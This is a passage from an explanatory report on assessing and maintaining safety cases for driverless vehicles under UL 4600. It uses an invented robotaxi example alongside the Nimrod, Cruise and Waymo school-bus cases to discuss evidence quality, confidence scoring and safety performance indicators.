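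The 90 per cent belief also needs support. In the example, difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones. That is a good reason to expect summer to be easier, but the 90 per cent figure is a judgement. The method would not help a company moving from dry streets into snow, which could not credibly claim that the new conditions were no worse. The threshold of one failure in 1,000 is also far looser than the robotaxi's limit of one late detection in 20,000 night-time encounters.

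Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. For now, the invented company would have to base its argument on what each update changes. Almost all the old mileage would still be relevant after a change to the layout of the passenger screen. If the company retrained the pedestrian detector, the record of the brakes would still apply, but the company would need new evidence that the cars still detect people in time.

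## Assessing whether the evidence supports the claims

The robotaxi company now has an argument, a set of test results and a plan for learning from its mileage. Before launch, someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support the claims. UL 4600 divides this work between the people who built the item and an independent assessor.

### Self-assessment and independent assessment

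In the self-assessment, experts within the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor mainly audits its completeness and traceability, as Koopman explains in the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor checks that the case covers what the standard requires and that every claim leads to evidence a reader can find.

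In the night-time branch, the two reviews would probably find different faults. An engineer on the team who knows about brakes should ask whether 4 m/s² still holds with worn tyres or on a hill. The independent assessor would trace the claim to the track report and notice that the report covers release 7 while the cars run release 9. But if nobody on the team thinks of the hill, an assessor who is mainly checking links may not either, and the argument could be complete and traceable but still wrong.

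Koopman's description dates from 2021. The second edition of UL 4600, published in March 2022, revised the requirements for both kinds of assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement. A company should therefore check the current text for each assessor's exact duties.

The assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements. It does not reproduce the safety case, and UL 4600 does not require the developer to show technical information to the public or any third party. A city official who read the invented company's report might learn that the company met the perception clauses, but not that it allows one late detection in 20,000 encounters.

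A company that conforms receives no special certification and may never announce its conformance. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the process ends when the independent assessor signs, but "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Nat Beuse, who worked on NHTSA's five-star ratings before joining Uber, said in the same article that people are initially drawn to the idea of a stamp of approval, but his team's framework was about building trust.

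A public mark could easily mislead passengers, who would probably think someone had tested the car against a fixed level of safety. A company aiming for 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles could display the same mark as one aiming for 1.2.

### In-house and outside assessors

The published version of UL 4600 requires only that the assessor be independent, so the assessor may be an employee, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm such as TÜV, UL, Intertek or Lloyd's Register. The approach behind the first draft called for external assessment, both for transparency and to capture lessons learned.

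Speed is a strong argument for using an employee. Waymo (2025) reports that an outside firm took several months to audit two of its safety programmes. If the invented company releases software every two weeks, a four-month audit would span eight or nine releases. An employee can review each release, look at raw data without negotiating a contract, and remember what the engineers promised last time.

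An employee who assesses the company's safety case depends on that company for pay and promotion, and a bad report would delay its launch. Someone who has worked there for years may also share the team's assumptions, such as the belief that pedestrians wait at the kerb. Because the report can stay private, nobody outside the company can tell how thoroughly the assessor challenged the safety case.

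An outside firm also has a conflict of interest, though a milder one, since the developer chooses it, pays it and may hire it again. It also has less time to learn how the system works. An assessor's independence probably depends more on their position than on who employs them. An employee who reports to the board and can put a refusal on record may be more independent than a consultant who reports to the head of engineering.

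The company could use both an employee and an outsider. The employee would assess each release, and once a year the outsider would recheck a random sample of the claims the employee had accepted. Suppose the case has 460 claims, as Aurora's framework does, and the employee has accepted them all. If the outsider checks 50 and rejects five, the best estimate is that 46 claims in the whole case are doubtful. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 100, but even 15 would be a good reason to review the employee's work.

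### The AVSC's best practice on claims and evidence

A traceability audit can show that a claim has evidence without showing that the evidence is good. On 14 October 2025, the AVSC published AVSC-D-04-2025, a best practice for assessing the quality of evidence in safety cases for "ADS-dedicated vehicles", which an ADS drives on every trip. AVSC (2025) calls for structured, transparent and repeatable assessments, in which assessors judge whether the arguments are credible, well supported, and consistent with industry expectations and the regulatory context. The document provides principles, criteria and examples to help assessors find gaps and evaluate uncertainties.

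The practice concentrates on claims that tests can support directly, which *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) calls the "lowest-level claims". Beuse says developers can use the practice with any notation. He now works at Aurora, which helped to write the practice, so his praise for it is not independent.

One such claim in the night-time branch concerns wet roads, where the car needs 40 m to stop at the new limit of 16 m/s. The average detection distance in the track tests was 45 m. An assessor would look for gaps, such as whether any pedestrian in the tests wore a dark coat, and for uncertainty in how much the distances varied. If they ranged from 44 m to 46 m, the results support the claim. If they ranged from 37 m to 53 m with the same average, the car would have hit the pedestrian in some tests.

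Repeatability is harder to achieve than it looks, because assessors will agree on some claims by chance. Suppose two assessors separately rate 100 claims as supported or unsupported and agree on 80. If each rates 80 per cent of claims as supported, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so agreeing on 80 is only modestly better than guessing. The company could have two people rate a batch of claims before the full assessment, then rewrite the criteria wherever they disagreed.

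Consistency between companies is a separate aim, and Darcyne Foldenauer, the AVSC's executive director, discusses the need for it in *Substantiating Safety*, a PAVEcast podcast episode about the practice. A shared method makes ratings easier to compare, but two developers can still write claims that are not equally hard to support. For example, "The car detects pedestrians at 30 m" is easier to support than the same claim at 50 m.

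Checking the lowest-level claims also cannot reveal a missing claim, such as one covering the combination of a slightly dirty lens and worn brakes. A top-down review can find some of these omissions. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a three-stage method that traces a developer's argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed, including the Open Autonomy framework, which Wagner co-wrote, and evaluates the quality of the evidence. Wagner has applied the method to safety cases from several developers, and considers systematic methods for evaluating such cases underdeveloped. This kind of comparison can miss omissions that the reference shares. The 2024 Open Autonomy framework had no cybersecurity argument, so a developer who had also left one out would not have found the omission by comparing the two.

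### Rating two claims from the robotaxi case

*Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes a more detailed way to rate individual claims. It begins with the parts of a safety case, which are claims, evidence, and any other entries the chosen format uses. The assessor then rates each claim on two kinds of support.

**Procedural support** is evidence that the company has formally specified a process for what the claim covers, such as a written rule that depot staff clean every lens each night. **Implementation support** is evidence that the company applied the process, such as cleaning records and spot checks.

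The assessor also rates the status of each piece of evidence separately from the claims it supports. This is useful because one document may support several claims. An approved, up-to-date report on dry-road braking has good status but is poor support for a claim about wet roads.

Finally, the assessor looks at the claims individually and together. Schnelle and colleagues provide scoring tables for these ratings and discuss who should govern the process and when to carry out assessments. They intend the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve. The ratings are a starting point for Waymo's wider "Case Credibility Assessment", which also examines the argument from the top down.

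The invented company tries the method on two claims, rating the support for each on its own scale from 0 (none) to 3 (full). The first claim is that the cars stay within 0.2 m/s of the 16 m/s limit at night. The second is that they detect a pedestrian too late no more than once in 20,000 night-time encounters.

| | Night speed limit | Late detections |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 3: a written requirement, a named owner and an automatic check of every trip | 3: a definition of "late", a sampling plan for clothing and lighting, and two reviewers for each case |
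| Implementation | 3: logs from 800,000 night miles show no breach | 1: staff followed the plan, but for only 8,000 encounters, with one late detection |
| Evidence status | Current release, complete, approved | Current release and approved, but 52,000 encounters short of the plan |
| Decision | Accept | Keep open |

The speed claim is easy to support because the cars record their speed all the time. The assessor should still ask who checked the speedometers for accuracy. If the company compared their readings with satellite positioning on a sample of cars, a score of 3 seems fair.

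One late detection in 8,000 encounters doesn't show whether the cars meet the detection target. If the true rate were exactly at the limit of one in 20,000, there would still be a 33 per cent chance of at least one late detection in that many encounters. But the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about one in 1,700, nearly twelve times the limit. The company had planned to collect 60,000 encounters without a late detection. After this one, it needs about 95,000 in total, with no more late detections.

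The implementation score is low because it includes the test results. If the company counted only whether staff had followed the procedure, the detection claim could score 3 for the work done so far. That would suit a claim about a process, such as "two people review every late detection", but not a claim about how well the car detects pedestrians, because staff can follow a good test procedure perfectly and still find that the car performs badly.

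When the company combines its scores for individual claims, it should give more weight to claims on which more risk depends. Late detection at night accounts for 0.05 of the 0.60 deaths allowed per 100 million miles, so a weak score for that claim should delay the launch, whereas a weak score for the wording of a passenger notice should not.

### Can confidence be a number?

Scores from 0 to 3 rank claims, but they do not show how confident the company should be in the top-level claim. Several methods are meant to calculate this confidence, starting from the evidence.

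*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes the first step as weighing the evidence and accepting the claim when the weight passes a threshold. One way to weigh evidence is to compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the late-detection rate is either one in 20,000, as the company hopes, or one in 2,000. Thirty successful stops on a track have a 99.9 per cent chance of happening at the lower rate and a 98.5 per cent chance at the higher rate, so they barely help distinguish the two. Ten thousand encounters without a late detection would be about 90 times more likely at the lower rate.

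A critic can still challenge the relevance of the evidence. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of evidence from a previous version of a system, which may look strong even though its relevance to the current version is uncertain. The calculation does not measure relevance, so the assessor has to use judgement to lower the weight of such evidence.

The next step is to use belief in the lower-level claims to determine belief in the claims they support. Diemert and Weber (2026) compare three ways of doing this in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. One, which they attribute to Hobbs and Lloyd, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims below it.

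The user gives each piece of evidence a belief between 0 and 1, then sets three things for every step in the argument. The *combinator* says whether the parent claim needs all of its supporting claims or only one. A *link weight* says how much belief in the parent falls if one supporting claim is false. The *leakage* allows for doubts that none of the supporting claims covers. If the parent needs all of its supporting claims, and the doubts about them are independent, belief in the parent is

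(1 − *k*) × [1 − *w*₁(1 − *b*₁)] × [1 − *w*₂(1 − *b*₂)] × …

Here *k* is the leakage, and *b* and *w* are the belief and link weight for each supporting claim.

Suppose the claim that the car stops for pedestrians at night depends on three others. The company's assessors have a belief of 0.95 that the car detects people in time, 0.80 that it correctly predicts when they will step out, and 0.98 that the brakes perform as assumed. Because a failure of any of the three would defeat the parent claim, the assessors set every link weight to 1. They set the leakage to 0.05. Belief in the parent claim is then (1 − 0.05) × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.71.

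The calculation helps show which claims to work on. Raising belief about prediction from 0.80 to 0.95 would lift the result from 0.71 to 0.84, while perfect confidence in the brakes would lift it only to 0.72. But the result depends on settings that are hard to defend. If an engineer argued that the car slows near anyone at the kerb, and so would often stop even after a wrong prediction, the assessors might reduce the link weight for prediction to 0.5. That change would raise the result to 0.80 without any new evidence.

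A belief of 0.71 means that the assessors think there is a 71 per cent chance that the claim, with its very low failure rate, is true, not that the car stops for 71 per cent of pedestrians. If the night-time death rate is 0.05 per 100 million miles when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false, the expected rate is 0.18, more than three times the allowance.

Multiplying beliefs causes problems in a large case. If a top claim needed all of 460 independent claims and the assessors had a belief of 0.99 in each, belief in the top claim would be about 1 per cent, which few people would consider a sensible assessment of a carefully built case. In practice, many doubts overlap and some claims matter much less than others, but the assessors would have to express both in the settings.

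The other two methods handle doubt differently. One is based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. The user gives each piece of evidence a verdict and a degree of confidence in that verdict, so the method can distinguish an untested claim from one on which good tests disagree. The other, Certus, uses nine verbal levels, from "reject" to "certain". The user can choose to give a parent claim the lowest level among its supporting claims. This avoids the collapse to 1 per cent, but a claim with one serious doubt then gets the same level as a claim with ten.

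Diemert and Weber estimated how much work each method takes. They modelled an argument of about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published cases, with roughly 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence. They assumed five minutes to judge a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how belief passes up the argument. They also assumed that software defaults would cover four steps in five.

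| Method | Decisions with defaults | Decisions without defaults | Hours with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 |

Two or three days' work is not much for a system that will carry passengers. However, these times were modelled rather than measured. Diemert and Weber also developed Certus, the method with the lowest estimate. Judging the evidence takes 11 of the 14 hours for the Bayesian network, so the total depends mainly on the assumed five minutes. Five minutes is enough to confirm that someone approved a document, but far too short to review a study of 8,000 pedestrian encounters. At an average of 30 minutes, the total would be 69 hours.

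Diemert and Weber cite a survey in which practitioners named effort as a key barrier to using such methods. A self-driving developer may have thousands of pieces of evidence, and assessing 2,000 of them at five minutes each would take one person about a month. The invented company would get most of the benefit by calculating confidence only for the branches with the largest shares of its risk budget, and using the results to decide what to test next. Making "confidence above 0.9" a condition of launch would be unwise, because anyone under pressure could reach 0.9 by adjusting a few link weights.

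### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

All of these methods assume that the people applying them want to find problems. Nancy Leveson, whose warning about confirmation bias led Waymo to add counter-arguments to its tables, argued in a 2011 paper that people who set out to show a system is safe can nearly always find evidence that it is. She would instead have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

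A well-known 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason showed that confirmation bias is real. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many proposed only sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and confidently announced a rule that was too narrow. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. An engineer who tests pedestrian detection only in conditions where it should work makes a similar mistake.

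The most cited example from safety engineering is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. When BAE Systems handed over the work, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

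The review supports Leveson's account of the psychology. It also weakens the case for relying on outside assessors, because Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job as independent adviser. An audit as simple as counting the open hazards should have stopped the sign-off.

Haddon-Cave found, however, that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended shorter safety cases that people could understand, written by those who knew the aircraft. Defenders of safety cases can therefore cite the accident as an example of what happens when a company does the work badly. But anyone can explain away any failure this way, and if a method is easy to do badly under ordinary commercial pressure, that counts against the method.

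The main practical reply to Leveson is to make the search for defeaters part of building the safety case. A team that has to record reasons why each claim might be false is doing some of what she recommends. Diemert and Weber's six published cases suggest that authors who use defeaters take them seriously. The cases average 99 defeaters and 144 claims. Five of them also report residual doubts, 100 in total, or about one for every five or six defeaters, so these authors included objections they could not yet answer. But people who publish their safety cases are probably more careful than average, and we cannot tell from the counts whether they missed the doubts that mattered most.

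There is little empirical evidence for or against the benefits of safety cases. A fair test would compare similar teams working on similar systems, some with safety cases and some without, and count the hazards each missed. This test would be hard to run, partly because serious accidents are rare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends safety cases for advanced AI models, acknowledges the criticism that they can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well.

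The invented company can at least measure how well its own reviewers find faults. Before an assessment, someone outside the review could plant 20 faults in a copy of the safety case, such as an outdated test report or a claim that supports itself. If the reviewers find 12 of the 20, they are catching about 60 per cent. If they also find nine genuine faults, the case probably started with about 15, so about six remain. Planted faults are likely to be easier to spot than real ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. The company could also use the exercise to try out Leveson's proposal on a small scale, by comparing reviewers who look for support with reviewers who look for faults.

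### What Waymo and Aurora have announced

Companies that conform to UL 4600 receive no public mark, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to announce. Waymo and Aurora have both made claims about assessment, but those claims are based on very different kinds of checking.

| Company and date | What the company announced | Who judged | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2024 | Validation of its programme for working with emergency crews | TÜV SÜD | Industry best practices |
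| Waymo, November 2025 | An audit of its safety case programme | TÜV SÜD | AVSC-D-04-2025 and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases |
| Waymo, November 2025 | An audit of its remote assistance programme | TÜV SÜD | The AVSC's best practice on remote assistance |
| Aurora, October 2025 | Closed safety cases for several releases | Aurora | Its own framework |
| Aurora, October 2025 | A standard of work that meets and exceeds AVSC-D-04-2025 | Aurora | AVSC-D-04-2025 |

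Waymo (2024) described the review of the emergency programme by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, as the first such validation in the industry. For the safety case audit, according to Waymo, TÜV SÜD reviewed the company's policies on writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, then interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. It found that the programme followed all the guidance in the AVSC practice and satisfied the ISO standard.

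This is better evidence than a company's opinion of itself, but its scope is narrow. TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. Waymo does not say that the auditors judged whether the cars are acceptably safe. In the robotaxi example, such an audit could confirm that the company has a sound procedure for counting late detections and that staff follow it, without showing whether the claim about late detections is true.

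Waymo's announcement summarises the findings but doesn't include the audit report, so readers cannot see what TÜV SÜD sampled or whether it had reservations. The timing is also a little odd, because the audit took several months but the AVSC practice had been public for less than seven weeks by the end of November. TÜV SÜD may have started with a draft or added the practice late in the audit.

Aurora's claims are less well supported. Beuse names no outside assessor for the closed safety cases or for the statement that Aurora exceeds the AVSC practice. Aurora has a strong reason to be careful, since its trucks now run without drivers, but that doesn't verify its claims.

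Neither Waymo's November announcement nor Beuse's article mentions UL 4600. The two companies may still conform, since a company can complete both of the standard's assessments without disclosing the result. Other developers may also have claimed conformance.

The remote assistance audit may be the most informative of the five announcements. TÜV SÜD spent several days on site observing the work and evaluated how Waymo trains its staff and puts its policies into practice. An assessment against UL 4600 could leave out this kind of observation of remote staff by an outside firm.

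## Keeping the safety case valid after deployment

The robotaxi company approves its launch using evidence it gathered before the cars carried passengers without a human driver. Some of that evidence will turn out to be wrong, and some will go out of date as streets, suppliers and software change, so the approval is provisional. UL Standards & Engagement says the safety case continues throughout the system's lifecycle, and section 16 of UL 4600 requires the developer to keep measuring whether its claims still hold.

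### Indicators tied to claims

Developers use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check whether the safety case remains valid after deployment. The first edition of UL 4600 defined SPIs loosely, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. The third edition uses a narrower definition, which Koopman and Kane proposed in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under this definition, an SPI is a measured value that the developer compares with a threshold as evidence about a particular claim in the safety case.

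A measurement without a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance indicator. How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers but may be unrelated to crashes. Even a camera's rate of missed pedestrians becomes a safety performance indicator (SPI) only when the safety case states how many misses the other sensors can make up for.

Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a claim is false if its SPI breaches the threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. For example, if the robotaxi company counts late detections from the cars' own logs, it will miss every pedestrian the cars never detected.

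Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as late detections, are meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends comparing the two kinds to check that the leading indicators predict harm.

### Five snowfalls in six months

In its risk budget, the robotaxi company assumed that unforecast snow would stop about 60 cars in their lanes twice a year. It therefore claims in its safety case that at most two such events will happen a year. It counts each snowfall as one event because the snow stops all the cars together, so counting them separately would be misleading.

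Five such snowfalls occur between January and June. The company expected one, because those months cover about half the snow season. If snowfalls arrive independently at the claimed rate, the chance of five or more is about 0.4 per cent, so the company has to reopen the claim.

It should have chosen the threshold beforehand. A low threshold gives false alarms, and a high one misses real problems:

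| Snowfalls in six months that trigger a review | Chance of a review if the true rate is two a year | Chance of a review if the true rate is ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% |

A threshold of three is sensible here because a needless review takes only a few days' work. But even if the claim were true, the count would breach that threshold in one half-year out of twelve, so for rare events like these a breach casts doubt on the claim but doesn't disprove it. Koopman and Kane make a similar point about budgeted events. If a safety case allows one incident in 100 million kilometres, a single incident may fall within that allowance, and only the whole fleet's record can show a trend.

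The season also matters. If the six months had run from October to March and included all the year's snow, the company would have expected two snowfalls, and the chance of five or more would have been about 5 per cent.

**Contain.** The company reduces exposure before anyone knows the cause. Ratiu and colleagues list options ranging from lowering speeds, to shrinking the operating area, to grounding the fleet. Here the company suspends service whenever rain is forecast and the temperature is below 3 °C. The restriction is justified because ten snowfalls a year would add 0.06 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the 0.04 budgeted for in-lane stops of every kind.

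Engineers looking for the cause discover that the forecasts are accurate for the airport, which is lower and warmer than the hills in the district.

The safety case relied on an unstated assumption that one forecast covered the whole district. To correct the argument, the company buys forecasts for the hills, writes the assumption down, and tests the new forecasts against past winters before it lifts the restriction. It could instead raise the claim to ten snowfalls a year, but it would then have to offset the extra risk by reducing the amount allowed in another row of the risk budget.

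Other claims that depend on the forecast also need rechecking. A forecast that missed snow on the hills would also have missed ice. The night-time pedestrian branch assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road. If ice cut that to 1 m/s², a car at 16 m/s would need 136 m to stop instead of 40 m. A team that repaired only the snow claim would probably have missed this problem, because nobody had reported any trouble with pedestrians.

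### Who acts on a breach

Someone has to receive the alarm and have the authority to restrict the fleet. A company's safety management system (SMS) establishes who does this, who is responsible for each hazard, who decides on a remedy, and who checks that it worked. SMSs are well established in aviation, where, as Koopman and Kane note, SPIs are mostly operational. UL 4600 also counts measurements of engineering work as SPIs, such as serious defects per thousand lines of code.

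In July 2023, the AVSC published a best practice on continuous monitoring and improvement after deployment. It recommends that developers and service providers monitor their fleets continuously and fix problems promptly. Acting promptly is the difficult part, because breaches can occur faster than a team can analyse them. For example, if one team needs four weeks to analyse each breach and a new one occurs every two weeks, the team will have analysed about six of thirteen after six months.

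Ratiu and colleagues treat the use of SPIs as an argument that can be wrong, and propose "meta-SPIs" to detect signs that it is. One flags a crash that happens without an earlier SPI breach lower in the safety case. Another flags breaches of the same SPI that arrive faster than staff can analyse them, and a third flags a breach that recurs after the company has deployed a fix. The paper does not test these monitors, but two well-documented failures show what they would need to detect.

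### After a crash

The third edition of UL 4600 covers making a vehicle safe after a crash and, according to UL Standards & Engagement, educational materials and procedures for handling a damaged vehicle. It also replaces "first responder" with "emergency responder" and adds examples of other people who may be at the scene. A tow-truck driver who has never seen the robotaxi company's car before needs to know how to stop it from driving off.

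A stopped car can need attention even if it hasn't crashed. The AVSC's practice on first responders, revised in April 2024, recommends that developers have an interaction plan before putting vehicles on public roads. That plan should tell a fire crew how to move one of the 60 cars stranded in the snow. A 2020 AVSC practice covers passengers who see an emergency and want to stop the car or call for help, and a 2023 practice covers remote assistance.

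These duties can conflict. After a crash, there is good reason to move a stopped car out of a traffic lane, but the car must not move if someone is underneath it.

### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

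The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

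The failed claim was that the car reaches a safe state after a collision without causing further harm. Counting injuries would not have revealed the problem in time. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered roughly 5 million miles, so between 0.05 and 0.5 earlier cases would be expected.

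A leading indicator might have done better. Minor collisions are much more common, and after each one engineers could have compared the type of impact the software recorded with what the video showed. A limit on wrong classifications, tied to the claim about pulling over, could have exposed the weakness while the collisions were still minor. Whether it would have done so depends on how often the software misclassified ordinary collisions, which the public accounts do not establish. Someone would also have had to think of a person under the car when writing the claim, because otherwise the safety case would have had no such claim to tie the indicator to.

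Cruise's handling of the aftermath was a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October. Staff intended the video to disclose the dragging, but a poor internet connection hampered playback and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early statements to the press also left it out. The department said it received the full footage on 13 October, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

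UL 4600 highly recommends metrics for safety culture, according to Ratiu and colleagues. Cruise could have measured the time between learning an important fact and telling the regulator, with a limit of one day. Staff would have breached that limit almost at once. But the alarm would have gone to the same managers who already knew what had happened, so it would have helped only if it also reached someone outside that group, such as an independent assessor or the board.

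### What a software update can undo

An update to one function can invalidate evidence about others. Suppose a new release improves the robotaxi's route planning but adds 0.1 s to its reaction time. On a wet road at 16 m/s, the stopping distance grows from 40 m to 41.6 m, which uses up about a third of the 5 m margin for pedestrians. In the earlier example of following another vehicle at 15 m/s on a dry road, the required gap grows from 22.8 m to 25.0 m. Every simulated test that assumed a reaction time of 0.5 s is also out of date.

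UL 4600 requires developers to address the risks of software updates (clause 14.6.2) and to consider whether the SPIs need updating too. Developers must also link SPI data to the configuration that produced it. Otherwise, good results from old releases could hide a bad month for the current one, as they can in crash statistics.

The AVSC's information report on change risk management, published in April 2023, provides a process for handling planned and unplanned changes in a vehicle's design or operation. Unplanned changes are easier to miss. If a supplier changes a lens coating without telling the robotaxi company, nobody there will open a change request, and the first sign may be a rise in late detections.

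### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had software that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a bus but drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. The older feature had not caused this before, so the change to prediction invalidated a claim about obeying the law.

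| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | The first event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
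| Mid-January 2026 | The Austin school district's count of violations reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The filing reports no collisions from this behaviour. It also shows that Waymo was already measuring something close to an SPI. Field monitoring identified the first event, and in October engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses. The filing gives no day, so it is unclear whether they started before NHTSA did. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo acted only under public pressure and that its explanation does not fit many of the videos, in which the cars neither stopped nor slowed.

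A strict threshold would have triggered an alarm quickly. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that in November the Austin district put the average at 1.5 violations a week, or three every two weeks. If Waymo's safety case had allowed one violation every four weeks in Austin, the chance of three or more in two weeks at that permitted rate would have been only 1.4 per cent. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a fix, and another 18 to finish installing it.

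The indicator would also have needed a source other than the driving software's own output, because software that wrongly classifies passing a bus as allowed will not log an error. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the bus drivers had not flagged any violations, and that the district found them by reviewing video from cameras on the buses after the Atlanta case. The count starts in the first week of classes in August. If any of the violations happened that early, the release that Waymo deployed broadly in September may not explain them all.

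The fix did not end the violations. The district counted five after Waymo told it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing them until 17 November, so some of those cars may have had the old software. The January violations are clearer evidence that the fix was incomplete. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's complaint that they came after both the update and the recall.

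One of them had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

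In this case the car had stopped, and the failed claim was about the accuracy of remote assistance. Waymo's outside audit, announced two months earlier, covered training and procedures, whereas a safety performance indicator (SPI) could measure how often staff give a wrong answer. Waymo might insert pictures with known answers into its assistants' normal work and set a limit on errors.

Ratiu and colleagues designed their third monitor for violations that recur after a fix, and their remedy is a better response or a tighter restriction. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, and Waymo declined. Koopman thinks Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its ODD until it could prove that the problem was solved. He argues that this was practical because districts publish their bus stops and times and Austin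 has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. His argument is persuasive because Waymo did not yet fully understand the fault, the people at risk were children, and the restriction would have affected only a few hours a day.

Koopman's comparison with human drivers is less convincing. Austin recorded 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per cent, and he puts the figure for human drivers at about 1 per cent. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and meets more buses than a private car does. If each robotaxi drove four times as far as a private car, the twelvefold gap would shrink to threefold. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a fairer measure and a better SPI.

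He also calls the incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. They badly weaken the claim that the company can find a fault, fix it and confirm that the fix works. Other branches of the safety case rely on that claim wherever the company leaves a problem to be corrected later. The incidents do not invalidate the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

The federal inquiry is still open. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining 2,895 vehicles to learn whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency has kept the total confidential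 and has not found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around buses and has received no citations since March.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

An SPI normally gives a yes-or-no result. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) instead use SPI results to adjust a numerical confidence in the claim as the vehicle drives. Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones around roadworks.

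The method divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. In tests before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and very little uncertainty.

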